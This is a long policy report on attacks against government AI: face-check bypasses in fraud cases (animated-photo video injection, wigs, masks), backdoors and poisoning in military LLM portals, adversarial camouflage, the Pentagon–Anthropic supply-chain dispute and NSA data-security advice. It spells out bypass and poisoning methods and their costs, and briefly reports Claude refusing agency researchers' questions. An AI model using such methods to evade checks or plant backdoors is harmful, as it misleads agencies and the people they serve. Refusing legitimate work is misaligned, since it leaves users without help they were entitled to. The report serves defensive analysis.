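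Agencies would not block some of those other sites, such as Wikipedia. VIGINUM found that a user had added two articles from the French Pravda site as sources for a French Wikipedia entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the entry was created. A ministry's analysts also need to read Russian state media, if only to learn what Moscow is claiming.

The official can do more by asking neutral questions and finding an independent source for any claim that matters. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online research at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. This takes almost no effort, but it won't help much when every page on the subject repeats the same Russian statement.

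## Face checks deceived for tax and benefit fraud

Fraudsters have changed official decisions by deceiving the AI face checks that governments use to confirm identity online. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit MITRE, records two examples. A group in Shanghai got past a Chinese tax platform's face check and issued false invoices, and a man from New Jersey collected California unemployment benefits under stolen names.

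### What a face check has to establish

A typical online check compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document or in an official register. A trained model scores how similar the two images are, and the system accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. The match is useful only if the reference photo is genuine and the selfie shows a living person who is really there. Liveness detection software tests for a living person, either by asking the user to nod or blink or by analysing the picture alone.

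A presentation attack is a form of evasion in which someone shows the sensor a false face, such as a photo, a mask or a video on a screen. The false face can be very crude. Local government employees in Wenzhou, in eastern China, used printed masks of absent colleagues to clock them in, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

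An attacker can also bypass the camera and send the system a prepared video. Security researchers call this an injection attack, and a better camera would not stop it.

### False invoices in Shanghai

The Chinese platform checked whether the person holding the phone matched the identity details they had entered. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, Shanghai prosecutors said the group bought other people's details and high-definition photos on an online black market. An app turned the photos into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. The platform received these videos instead of the phone camera's picture and accepted them. A shell company could then issue official tax invoices to the group's clients.

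A false invoice is valuable because it lets the buyer deduct a cost it never incurred. At a tax rate of 25%, a company that invents 1 million yuan of costs saves 250,000 yuan in tax, so it will pay the seller well for the invoices.

The group's invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. A copy of the ATLAS record in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, claims that the fraudsters managed to "collect $77 million", which seems to confuse the value of the invoices with the money made from them. Another Chinese case gives a rough idea of the difference. In Lianyuan, a network of 29 shell companies issued false invoices involving 260 million yuan, and the authorities confiscated 9.55 million yuan in illegal gains, according to VATupdate's *Unveiling a Five-Layer Fake Invoice Network* (2025). If the Shanghai group earned the same share, its takings would have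 been:

500 million × (9.55 ÷ 260) ≈ 18 million yuan, or about $2.8 million

The real figure could be well above or below this, but the South China Morning Post also wrote of "millions of yuan".

The platform wrongly trusted the video feed from the applicant's own phone and took an animated photo for a living person. The face-matching model was probably correct, because the videos did show the faces of the people whose identities the group had bought. AVID labels the attack an "adversarial example", which describes this case poorly because the term usually means an input with small changes designed to make a model produce a wrong output.

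*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) found that most of the face-verification apps it examined, some with billions of downloads, were vulnerable to at least one of four kinds of attack. An attacker might need only one photo of the victim.

Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced in January 2021 that they had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. That October, Xinmin Evening News (2021) reported on what appears to be the same case, without naming anyone. It said a very large false-invoice case had exposed the face fraud, so investigators seem to have found it through the invoices, not through a warning from the face check. The people involved were criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information. They had also helped others get past face checks in apps for government services,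 security, payments and shopping.

Specialists of this kind can work cheaply. In April 2021, police in Hefei broke up a gang that animated photos so that customers could register phone cards in other people's names. One suspect said a video cost 2 to 10 yuan (about 30 cents to $1.50), according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2022).

### One man and 180 claims in California

Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims with California's Employment Development Department, using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. The department processed claims only after ID.me, a private company, had verified the claimant's identity. The department approved dozens of Jaklitsch's claims, and a bank posted debit cards to addresses he controlled. He sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. The best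 source for the case is the U.S. Attorney's Office's May 2023 press release, *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*.

Early reports gave much lower figures. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* mentions 78 claims, about 68 of them successful, and roughly $900,000. Those figures were allegations from the start of the case, so the later ones are more reliable.

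Jaklitsch wore cheap wigs and a beard both in his selfies and in the photos on his false driving licences, according to Frank on Fraud, a blog about financial crime. If so, the face-matching model was again probably right that the selfie and the licence showed the same man. He was also alive and in front of the camera. The check failed because it accepted a forged licence as evidence of what the real person looked like. Comparing the selfie with the photo held by the office that issued the genuine licence would probably have exposed him.

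ID.me caught him through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement. Frank on Fraud says the company linked the claims because the same puffy wig and beard kept appearing, and that the investigation began in December 2020. If that date is right, the fraud continued for about a year afterwards.

Jaklitsch's prison sentence also covers an earlier fraud that required no disguise. In the summer of 2020, he or his accomplices applied for pandemic loans from the federal Small Business Administration in the names of real businesses. Applicants had to supply very little evidence and affirm that their statements were true. These applications brought in over $1.2 million in two months, so even a weak identity check can be much better than none.

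Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, measured how much such checks help. They used 35 million debit card transactions to identify cards with suspicious patterns, then compared states that adopted identity verification at different times in 2020 and 2021. Verification cut payouts to suspicious cards by 27% and had little effect on payouts to other cards. The result suggests that the checks stopped some fraud but missed much of it, although a suspicious pattern does not prove fraud.

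### Why this pays when tampering with a frontier model may not

Banerjee and Aarne do not list criminals among the main suspects for tampering with frontier models, because the work is difficult and pays badly. The two frauds are consistent with this, since neither required altering a model's weights or training data. The fraudsters only had to give a finished system false evidence, and they could try again with another stolen identity if an attempt failed.

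The payoff was also direct. Jaklitsch's fraud caused an average loss per claim, including the failed ones, of at least:

$3,400,000 ÷ 180 ≈ $18,900

Even if the stolen details and forged licence for each claim had cost him $500 (a hypothetical figure), he would have spent only $90,000. An attacker who poisons a frontier model has no such direct way to make money from it.

In benefit fraud, collecting the money is harder than deceiving the face check. Jaklitsch collected it using postal addresses and cash machines, both of which leave evidence.

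### What is different about a government check

Private companies can also lose money to a false face, but a benefits agency exists to pay people who qualify, so once it accepts a false identity, it may do much of the remaining work for the fraudster. In California, identity was not the only condition for payment, and the department still turned down many of Jaklitsch's claims. When a claim succeeded, though, a bank card came in the post. In Shanghai, the government paid the group nothing, but passing the face check let the group produce documents that other companies could use to defraud the tax authority.

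Fraudsters can also target government checks using the identities of people who have never used the service. Emptying a bank account requires a victim who has one, but a benefit fraudster can open a claim in the name of almost anyone whose details are for sale. The victim may not find out until they lose their job and apply for benefits themselves.

A single supplier can also serve many agencies. ID.me verifies identities for 20 federal and 45 state agencies, according to the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group. The Alliance counted more than 7,000 underground postings about defrauding ID.me, including some offering compromised accounts and ways round the checks. Many may be worthless, since people who sell stolen identities also cheat their customers, but a method that works could be useful against dozens of agencies. The IRS, the federal tax service, uses identity checks to protect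 more than 30 online applications, and GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) called for stronger oversight of the programme.

People who depend on these checks can't switch to another provider the way a customer can change banks when an app stops working. California, for example, has only one unemployment department. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that attackers tried to knock ID.me offline by flooding it with traffic soon after it began working with the state.

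The lack of an alternative makes it hard for an agency to solve the problem by being stricter. Suppose that an agency receives 1 million claims, that 10,000 are fraudulent, and that its face check accepts 5% of the fraudsters and rejects 3% of the genuine claimants:

fraudsters accepted = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

genuine claimants rejected = 990,000 × 0.03 = 29,700

About three quarters of the people the face check rejects are entitled to the money. A shop could accept losing these customers, but the agency has to give them another way to prove who they are, such as a video call with an official. Fraudsters will then try to get through the video call instead.

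### Deepfakes against Brazil's gov.br

More recent cases involve better fakes. In May 2025 Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group that allegedly took over accounts on gov.br, the national platform for online public services. The police had five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, according to Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no Gov.br*. Investigators said the group used manipulated videos, AI-altered images and realistic 3D masks, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reported. Some of the faces belonged to dead people, whose accounts gave access to benefits.

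These are allegations, but they illustrate the danger of using one login for thousands of services. A fraudster who gets into a gov.br account can look for any benefits attached to it without defeating a separate check for each.

The tools are also easy to obtain. In December 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a case in which testers at iProov, a company that sells face checks, used widely available face-swapping software to pass liveness checks under a false identity. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes this as an injection attack in a test environment. The case shows that the method can work, but iProov has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of other systems, and the test targeted the kind of identity check banks use.

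404 Media's *Inside the Face Fraud Factory* describes an underground site that sells fraudsters videos of real people turning their heads and blinking for the camera. Because these videos aren't deepfakes, software that looks for signs of AI generation would find none.

### How well detection works

The best recent public test is the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran with support from NIST and others. It tested how well products match faces, check documents and detect false faces (presentation attacks). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that products detected false faces better than they checked documents but far worse than they matched faces, and that results varied widely between products. This fits the two fraud cases, in which face matching was probably the part that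 worked.

Such tests measure two kinds of error:

attack acceptance rate = false faces accepted ÷ false faces presented

false rejection rate = genuine people rejected ÷ genuine people presented

Identy.io's product had an attack acceptance rate of zero, the best of the 18 liveness systems tested, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. A system could achieve that rate by rejecting everyone, so the false rejection rate matters too. Biometric Update named another company, Idemia, as the leader among active systems, the group that included Identy.io's product.

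A score of zero also does not mean that no attack can succeed. If a system stops all n attacks in a test, the highest acceptance rate p that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at the usual 95% confidence level) satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 test attacks, p is about 1%, so fraudsters who made 10,000 similar attempts might succeed up to 100 times. They can also invent attacks that the testers did not try.

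Agencies should be careful with suppliers' own accounts of the results. Paravision (2026) says it outperformed the best active system in security, which is hard to reconcile with Identy.io's zero unless the two companies are using different measures. Another company, Aware, says its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B and its passive system blocked every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. Those claims don't show how each system did against the remaining attacks. The organisers gave the products code names, so a company with poor results can keep quiet, and an agency may have to ask its supplier which code name its product had.

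A good score against presentation attacks is also weak evidence that a system can detect injection. In a presentation attack, a working camera films a false face, whereas injection replaces the video feed and takes other methods to detect. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on technical data about how cameras behave during genuine sessions, without relying on the picture, and reports that it identified injection attempts effectively. Such a check might have helped in Shanghai, but not against Jaklitsch, who used a real camera.

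Neither method helps when a claimant uses their real identity to make a false claim. Krebs on Security described people who let fraudsters file claims in their names for a share of the money, and who were told that if the police came, they should say someone had stolen their identity.

Agencies therefore also need to look for patterns across claims, as ID.me did. Searching for the same face under several names would catch a man who reused a wig, but it works less well for a large population. If a face-matching model wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, comparing a new selfie with 10 million stored faces will produce about ten false matches. The stored faces would also be a target for thieves. The agency could reduce false alarms by investigating a match only when something else links the claims, such as a shared postal address, since Jaklitsch needed somewhere to receive the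 cards even if he changed his wig for every claim.

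## Military work on a few companies' models: GenAI.mil and Maven

Fraudsters beat the face checks by making a government system produce a wrong answer that officials then acted on. A foreign army could gain far more from a wrong answer in a military system. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses commercial AI models in two large systems. GenAI.mil is a general chatbot portal for its staff. Maven, from the software company Palantir, supports intelligence work and target selection.

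### What each system can reach

The department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, intending it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT became available on 31 August 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by mid-2026. Both figures come from Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, and don't show how often people use the portal.

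All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Edwards places the portal at Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified networks. Edwards probably confuses the portal with separate agreements for those networks, since the same article quotes Stanley saying the department was still "looking at" higher classification levels.

The portal's models mostly work with what users give them. ChatGPT's military version offers chat, file uploads and customised assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official complained to Vincent in September that users could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or have it "inside my inbox". The remark about agents is hard to reconcile with Stanley's count of 100,000. He may have been counting simple customised chatbots, or the official's office may have lacked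 a tool that others had.

These limits frustrate users but also protect them. EchoLeak let an outsider influence Copilot by email, but an outsider who emails a colonel can't influence GenAI.mil unless the colonel pastes in or uploads the text. This protection may not last. The same official said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, and expected the department to close that gap eventually.

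Maven began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, video and other intelligence on a map where staff can select targets, and it uses commercial language models alongside its image-recognition models. An attacker could therefore try to manipulate Maven's output through an image, a document or another source of intelligence, although accessing the system directly would require getting into a classified network.

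Edwards reports that the department also launched a project called Agent Network in mid-2026 to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision. This gives people less time to notice errors in the output.

### A wrong answer can be worth more than a stolen file

An attacker who can corrupt a model's answers can influence what the other side does next, while stealing a file reveals only what that side knew on the day of the theft. For example, if a model leaves one fuel depot out of a summary, a planner may send too few trucks, and there is no missing file or unusual download to prompt an investigation.

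The damage depends on how much people rely on the answers. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The rule was meant to make them practise, but it also gives a model some influence over everything that office receives. The department is also testing AI agents on part of the paperwork for approving new software. An attacker who could make such an agent overlook a weakness might get a flawed program onto a military network without breaking in.

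Suppose that people send a portal a million queries a day, which is less than one for each user of GenAI.mil, and that a fault corrupts one answer in 10,000:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 corrupted answers a day

If the fault occurs at random, most of the affected answers will be about matters like travel forms and will do little harm. An attacker would prefer a fault that appears only when a question mentions a particular port. A backdoor could produce such a fault.

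Even the random fault would be hard to find. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day would see about three corrupted ones in 30 days. But if the model also makes ordinary mistakes in 1% of its answers, the reviewers would see about 300 of those as well, and they might not be able to tell which three were deliberate.

Corrupting answers also has disadvantages for the attacker. Unlike a thief, who can read a stolen document at once, an attacker who plants a false answer may never learn whether anyone believed it. Staff may check the answer against another source and find the fault. Even then, the attacker may benefit, because a headquarters that discovers one corrupted answer during a crisis may have to stop using the model altogether.

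### Hiding from image recognition

An enemy can use evasion to make a military system produce a wrong output without access to its computers, by changing what the cameras record. Armies have long camouflaged their equipment against human observers. They can now also disguise it from a model, which may rely on different features of an image.

Image recognition can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since then, but an enemy who knows the conditions in which they perform poorly can choose to move at those times.

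In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether people could evade a robot trained to detect them. Engineers spent six days training the robot's software on Marines walking around it. They then asked eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed the pair giggling under the box, but the software had been trained only on people walking. This account is an official's recollection of a small trial, so it doesn't show how often systems now in use would fail.

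The Marines needed no knowledge of the model, but an attacker with full access to one can design a more precise disguise. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) calculated a pattern for a 3D-printed turtle that made an image classifier label it a rifle in 82% of photographs taken from many angles. They used a public model, so they could repeatedly adjust the pattern and check the effect. Someone trying to hide a tank from Maven would normally have to guess how its models work, unless they had a stolen copy of the weights.

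A pattern that fools a camera may not fool radar or infrared sensors, and a strange pattern on a tank might attract a human analyst's attention. Combining several kinds of sensor therefore makes evasion harder, as long as staff don't dismiss the one reading that conflicts with the others.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to test such attacks under realistic conditions by creating a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would, with physical disguises, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. This is more informative than a laboratory test on still images because the attack has to work on the whole system, including its operators.

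### The dispute over Claude

A military system can also lose a model without any enemy action. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude removed from all its systems after it and Anthropic failed to agree on what the military could use the model for.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. When the department and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

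Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department argued that the military, not a private company, must decide how to use its tools within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

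Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later described the restrictions more broadly. He said in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's order lists only the two restrictions as still in dispute. Michael may have been referring to the company's terms for ordinary customers.

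Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke a law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

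The security case was based on a four-page memo from Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might degrade over time, and that it was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The evidence in court contradicted the claim that Anthropic could alter a model in use. A deployed copy of Claude doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department and cloud companies test before use. The government dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

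That concession also applies to Claude's replacements. If someone can hide harmful behaviour in a model during training, the department faces that risk with every supplier. The court noted that the government had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases. The poisoning experiments suggest one possible reason, since models with planted backdoors scored almost normally on standard tests. But this is a reason to test all suppliers' models better, not just Anthropic's.

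### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the laws define the term differently. FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA, section 4713 of Title 41 |
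|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product or its data |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

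In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had denied it a fair procedure before acting. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government was also talking to Anthropic about using its Mythos model. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose penalties this broad.

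The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It was unwilling to interfere with how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation, and the majority held that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

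The majority relied partly on two incidents, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and in the other, Anthropic said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California order describes what appear to be the same events differently. According to the order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the order's account of the second incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

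Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by another law firm, adds that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, any AI supplier could pose a risk. The majority has a point about reliability, whatever one thinks of the designation. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a model will refuse a task, and the reason for a refusal matters little at that point.

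The litigation was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, based on three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

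In the meantime, contractors remain subject to the surviving designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises those on defence programmes to treat it as an active requirement. According to Mondaq, however, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer instructs it to in writing. Either way, a contractor needs to know where it uses Claude, including inside products bought from other suppliers.

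### How long it took to leave

On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. These are his own estimates, and he was the official in charge of the move.

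Michael then admitted that one of the department's mistakes, separate from the dispute, was that it had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried mainly about quality, since a single supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with a worse tool.

The timing shows a more serious problem with relying on one model. War with Iran began within days of the dispute, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations there even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. The department therefore used in wartime a model it had just declared a security risk, even though it had chosen to end the relationship and set its own timetable, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. If the department had instead discovered a backdoor in Claude, it would have had to choose between using a model it knew was compromised and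 going without one.

Michael said the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. That may be true, but he had a strong interest in the move's success and gave no test results. By November he was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for the work that Anthropic refused to support. He did not say whether it still used Claude for anything else.

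The government has also found it hard to do without Anthropic entirely. The California order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that excluding Anthropic could cut the government off from such tools, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were arguing for one side in the case, but the difficulty they describe is real, because a second supplier is a poor substitute if only the first has a model that can do the job.

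### Whether four suppliers are safer than one

The department now says it wants to avoid dependence on any single AI company. Suppose it uses four suppliers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one's model in a given year. If those chances are independent:

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

chance that all four are compromised = 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0006%

With a single supplier, the chance that the department has a compromised model and the chance that it has no sound model left would both be 5%. Adding three more suppliers makes the first chance much higher and the second far lower.

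Having four suppliers is clearly better if the department mainly needs a working model at all times. But if it gives all four the same sensitive data, the data is harder to keep secret, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the department uses the models. If it sends each query to one of the four at random, an average of 5% of queries still go to a compromised model, but a single compromised model can affect only a quarter of all queries.

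The department could do better by putting an important question to all four models and accepting an answer only if at least three agree. An attacker who wants it to accept a false answer would then have to compromise at least three of them:

(4 × 0.05³ × 0.95) + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.05%

This costs about four times as much, and someone has to identify which disagreements between the models have causes other than an attack. The extra expense and work might be reasonable for a list of targets but would make no sense for a travel form.

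All these figures assume that the suppliers fail independently, which is probably wrong. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so one set of planted pages could affect several models. Developers may also train on output from one another's models. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, answers written by Google's Gemma 3 carried a hidden bias into OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Suppliers can also share computers. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Several are better known for cloud services or chips than for language models, so the seven agreements don't provide seven independent models. If two models run in the same company's data centre, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account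 there may reach both.

Shared code creates the same problem, because different companies' models often run on the same free software, and a malicious change to it could affect them all. Every language model in Maven also depends on Palantir's software for its information. If an attacker falsifies a report before it reaches the models, all four might give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make it more convincing.

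Even a small shared weakness outweighs the benefit of independence. Suppose that, besides the separate risks, there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in a shared cloud service exposes all four models. The chance that all four are compromised rises from 0.0006% to slightly more than 1%, about 1,600 times as high. The department would reduce this risk more by moving two of the models to a different cloud than by adding a fifth supplier on the same cloud.

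A large department can also have many suppliers and still depend on one for each task. Michael said the models have "different attributes depending on the mission", which is a good reason to let each unit choose its own. But a unit that always uses Grok will develop its instructions, checks and habits around Grok. If Grok becomes unavailable, another unit's experience with ChatGPT will help little unless the first unit has permission to use ChatGPT and has tested it on the same work.

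Stanley said that approving software for military networks can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date. A backup therefore needs approval and regular use before anyone has to rely on it. The department could find out which units are ready by switching off one supplier for a day during an exercise and seeing what stops working.

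## What agencies are told to do: the 2025 guidance on AI data security

In May 2025 six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, including the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued joint advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is mainly for organisations that use AI day to day, such as civilian agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers three risks: bad data from suppliers and public sources (the data supply chain), malicious changes to data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use no longer resembles its training data.

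### Buying a dataset

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency wants a better forgery checker and buys 500,000 payslips from a data company, each labeled as genuine or forged. The company supplies 400,000 of them as image files. The other 100,000 are only links to specimen payslips on the websites of employers and payroll firms.

Some of those websites will have closed since the company made its list. Anyone can buy an expired web address and put different images there, an attack called split-view poisoning. The NSA and its partners report that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a public dataset for about $1,000. For one dataset, COYO-700M, it could cost as little as $60.

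The defence is a hash, a kind of checksum that changes if even one pixel of the image does. If the data company recorded a hash for each image, the agency can recalculate it after downloading the image and discard the file if the hashes differ. This protects against someone who buys an expired address, but not against an image that was already false when the company recorded its hash.

NSA and its partners also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". A certificate may help an agency recover its money if the supplier lied, but a supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

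Public web text is harder to check because there is often no original hash to compare it with. One suggestion is to accept an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site but would be much less effective against an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on nearly 200 sites. NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it. An agency can follow this advice for its own training, but the general model it buys was probably already trained on such data.

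### Signing the data and recording changes

A hash doesn't help if an intruder can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature prevents this by combining the hash with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the file)

Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The benefits agency therefore signs the payslips when they arrive and checks the signature before each training run. If an intruder has relabelled 90 forged payslips as genuine, the check fails. NSA and its partners advise then stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

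A signature proves that a file has not changed since it was signed, not that its contents were true. If someone at the data company mislabelled the 90 payslips before delivery, the agency will sign the false labels and every later signature check will pass. An intruder who steals the secret key can also sign whatever they like.

The agency's staff will need to change the data too, for example to crop images, correct labels or add new forgeries. The advice is to save each change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it, in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. This gives the agency a provenance record. One common way to build such a ledger is to calculate each entry's hash from both its contents and the previous hash:

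hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

A dishonest caseworker can still add poisoned examples, because the caseworker has permission to add data and a valid key to sign it with. If the agency finds out, it can use the ledger to list everything the caseworker added, identify the models trained on it and retrain them without it. Without the ledger, the agency might have to discard the whole dataset.

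A permanent ledger also makes it harder to delete old records, and NSA and its partners accept that deletion may be necessary. The agency could store the payslips elsewhere and keep only their hashes in the ledger, so it could delete a payslip without breaking the chain.

### Keeping the data secret

Encryption protects the payslips if a thief steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, but not if the thief logs in with a caseworker's password, because the system decrypts files for logged-in users. Access controls limit what that thief can open, and monitoring may reveal that one account has suddenly downloaded 50,000 payslips.

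NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. At the benefits agency, a summary of a medical letter would need the same protection as the letter. This advice discourages staff from pasting the summary into a less secure system, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which works through access the user already has.

The agency can also replace the names and account numbers on the payslips with realistic invented ones, a technique called masking. The forgery checker probably doesn't need the real ones, and an attacker can't extract details that were never in the training data. Differential privacy is another option, though it reduces accuracy, as described earlier. Neither technique detects falsified labels.

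### Looking for poison

Before each training run, the agency should look for examples that differ statistically from the rest. This might catch 500 payslips from an employer that doesn't exist. It is much less reliable against poisoned examples designed to look ordinary. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, even a filtering model given information about the attack missed nearly all the poisoned examples.

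Banerjee and Aarne calculate what a much better filter would achieve. If 250 poisoned documents must get through a filter that catches 99.9% of them, the attacker needs:

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

They point out that this is still only about 0.00029% of the text that a very large model might train on. But an attacker pays for each document, so at the earlier illustrative price of $1 a page, the filter raises the cost from $250 to $250,000, which would put off many attackers. A more serious problem is that an attacker who learns how the filter works may be able to write pages that it nearly always misses. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model far larger than any in the experiment.

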